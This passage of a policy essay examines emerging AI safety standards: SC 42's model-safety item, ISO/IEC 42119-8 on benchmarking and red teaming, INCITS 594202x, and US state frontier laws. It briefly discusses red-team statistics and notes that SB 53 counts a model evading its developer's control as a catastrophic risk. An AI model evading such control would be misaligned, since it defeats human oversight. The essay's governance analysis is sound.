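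There is no public sign that the United States has tried either route. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggested a small group of like-minded countries for this kind of work. Starting in one country would make the initial group even smaller and postpone persuading the others.

### SC 42's preliminary work on model safety

James Gealy of SaferAI is leading a new SC 42 preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen, which interviewed him in May 2026. Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, and took lessons about risk management from the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart in 1986 after managers approved a launch despite engineers' warnings about its seals in cold weather. The organisation had no reliable way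 for those warnings to stop the launch. A safety standard for AI could address the same weakness without solving any open problem in machine learning.

The title is broad enough to cover a frontier model or a medical app. SC 42 has published nothing that settles whether the work will deal with dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Gealy's other work makes dangerous capabilities more likely to be covered, since SaferAI models how systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could increase the harm from cyberattacks. He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management, so he knows the approach that defines risk by harm to people.

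With a preliminary work item, SC 42 has agreed only to explore the subject and may still drop it. No national body has yet had to vote for a standard or promise experts to write one. The item will lapse if nobody turns it into a formal proposal in time, and a proposal would have to go through the same ballots and drafting stages as any other SC 42 standard.

SC 42's earlier item on ethical and societal concerns took a year to reach the proposal ballot. If the safety item began in spring 2026 and moved at the same pace, countries would vote on a project in spring 2027. With the usual 36 months of work after approval, the standard would be published around mid-2030.

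### Benchmarks and red teaming in ISO/IEC 42119-8

Gealy also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming large language models. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that officials proposed the standard at an international plenary in April, citing gaps in testing and saying that standards had to keep up with the technology.

Benchmarks and red teams find different kinds of problems. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but it misses anything the questions don't cover. A red team keeps changing its approach until something works. It can find surprising failures, but two teams may get very different results from the same model, depending on their skill and time.

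A standard could make red-team results much more informative just by requiring testers to report how many attempts they made. Suppose a team tries 300 times to get instructions for an attack and the model refuses every time. If the attempts are independent and typical of what real attackers would do, the team can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. Attackers who made 10,000 similar attempts might still succeed up to 100 times. After only 30 failed attempts, the upper limit is almost 10%. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers and so succeed more often than these limits suggest.

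None of this sets a limit on how many successes are acceptable. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could still help with catastrophic risk, because a threshold in 594202x or in a company's own framework is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. The standard would not have to contain the tests itself. MLCommons, which hopes its benchmarks will inform international standards, could supply some.

SC 42 relies heavily on one person, Gealy, for these projects. He edits the testing standard and leads the safety item, in addition to his work in Europe. If he changed jobs, both projects could lose much of their momentum.

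### How these projects differ from earlier ones

| Project | Who brought it | Expertise | Who might use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE superintelligence chapter, 2016 | Committee led by staff of two safety non-profits | AI safety | Nobody in particular |
| IEEE P3395, 2023 | An IEEE standards committee | Infrastructure, security, physics | Few obvious users |
| SC 42's TS 25568, 2024 | China's national body | Project leader from Alibaba | Companies that want public trust, and their auditors |
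| INCITS 594202x, 2026 | Not public, with early support from the Frontier Model Forum | Panellists from Microsoft, NIST and Berkeley | Developers that must publish safety frameworks |
| SC 42's item on model safety, 2026 | Not public, led by Gealy | Risk modelling, spacecraft testing | Unclear so far |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, 2026 | Officials at the Singapore plenary | The same editor | Anyone who tests or buys language models |

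The superintelligence committee had specialists but no prospective users for its work, and P3395 had few of either. The Chinese proposal had a developer's support and a commercial rationale, but it had to cover everything from pathogens to copyright. INCITS 594202x is the first of these projects to focus on severe risks with the open support of the American companies whose models create those risks. The best explanation may be that several of those companies are now legally required to document what they do.

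### Did state laws create the demand?

California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies used to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but officials can now use these frameworks against the companies that wrote them.

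SB 53 gives developers a reason to want a standard. As passed, it requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. That is awkward to explain when no national standard on frontier risk exists, and a finished 594202x would give developers one to cite.

INCITS's work might not cover the law's whole definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, as well as help with weapons and certain cyberattacks. If INCITS covered only the two examples in ANSI's announcement, developers would have to work out the rest for themselves.

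Audits could increase demand for standards. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own framework, but needs some external standard to judge whether the framework is any good.

The timing fits too, since INCITS's project was approved within eight months of California's law. But neither ANSI nor the Forum mentioned the state laws when they announced it, and the Forum had been working on safety frameworks since 2024, before any of these laws existed. The Forum traces the frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions. The laws may therefore have made an existing plan more urgent.

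Demand also came from the federal government. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to support industry-led standards instead of creating a new federal body to regulate AI, as ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) approvingly reported. By July the government was negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). A company that wants to avoid a federal regulator has good reason to show that industry can write a serious standard.

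These motives would be easier to tell apart if developers cited 594202x in the frameworks they publish under state law, but they can't do so meaningfully until it has a text.

### Will developers write lenient rules for themselves?

Many people will be suspicious of a safety standard that the developers' own association promotes, and with some reason. Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design suitable practices and has officials check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail required in the frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If INCITS publishes a short, undemanding template before California decides, a company could follow it and point to a national standard, which would make it much harder for officials to argue that the company's framework is inadequate.

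This is more likely because the drafters are starting from developers' frameworks, which are specific about dangers but often don't justify their thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues found. A standard that copied these frameworks would also lack those justifications, and weaker companies would then have official approval for leaving them out.

The usual reply is that ANSI's procedure stops any one group from taking over. The January edition of ANSI's (2025) rules requires a committee to give public notice of its work, promptly consider written objections and seek a balance of interests. Traditionally, balance means that no interest group makes up more than a third of a body that writes safety standards, or a majority of one that writes other standards. Anyone with a direct interest can join or comment, including the safety researchers who had no say when companies wrote their original frameworks.

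These rules are a real constraint on votes, but I doubt votes are where the problem lies.

The 2024 membership list of INCITS's AI committee includes John Deere, Visa and Kaiser Permanente, so frontier developers would make up well under a third of its members. But few of the other members could tell whether a proposed test for biological misuse was too easy. The rules also require a committee to consider objections but not to accept them, and they prescribe outreach as the remedy for a lack of balance.

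This makes outside experts more important. Some are connected to the project, including Raman and Dunietz, but their appearance on a panel is weak evidence that they will influence the text. The pool of independent specialists is also small, and developers hire from it. Singer and colleagues disclose that one writer who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

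Neither side can prove its case until there is a draft, which outsiders could then score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If the INCITS draft did no better on those criteria than the average framework, the critics would have a strong argument. Comparing successive drafts would show whether objections from outside the industry had changed anything.

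Developers may also set their rules outside INCITS and ISO/IEC. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They planned to model it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). All three companies then signed the White House accord, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

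The new authority could adopt 594202x and penalise members that broke it, which INCITS cannot do. It could also write its own rules without following ANSI's requirements on balance and public comment. If it did, the largest developers would have much less reason to finish the INCITS standard, and the outsiders who had joined the committee might be negotiating with companies that no longer needed the result.
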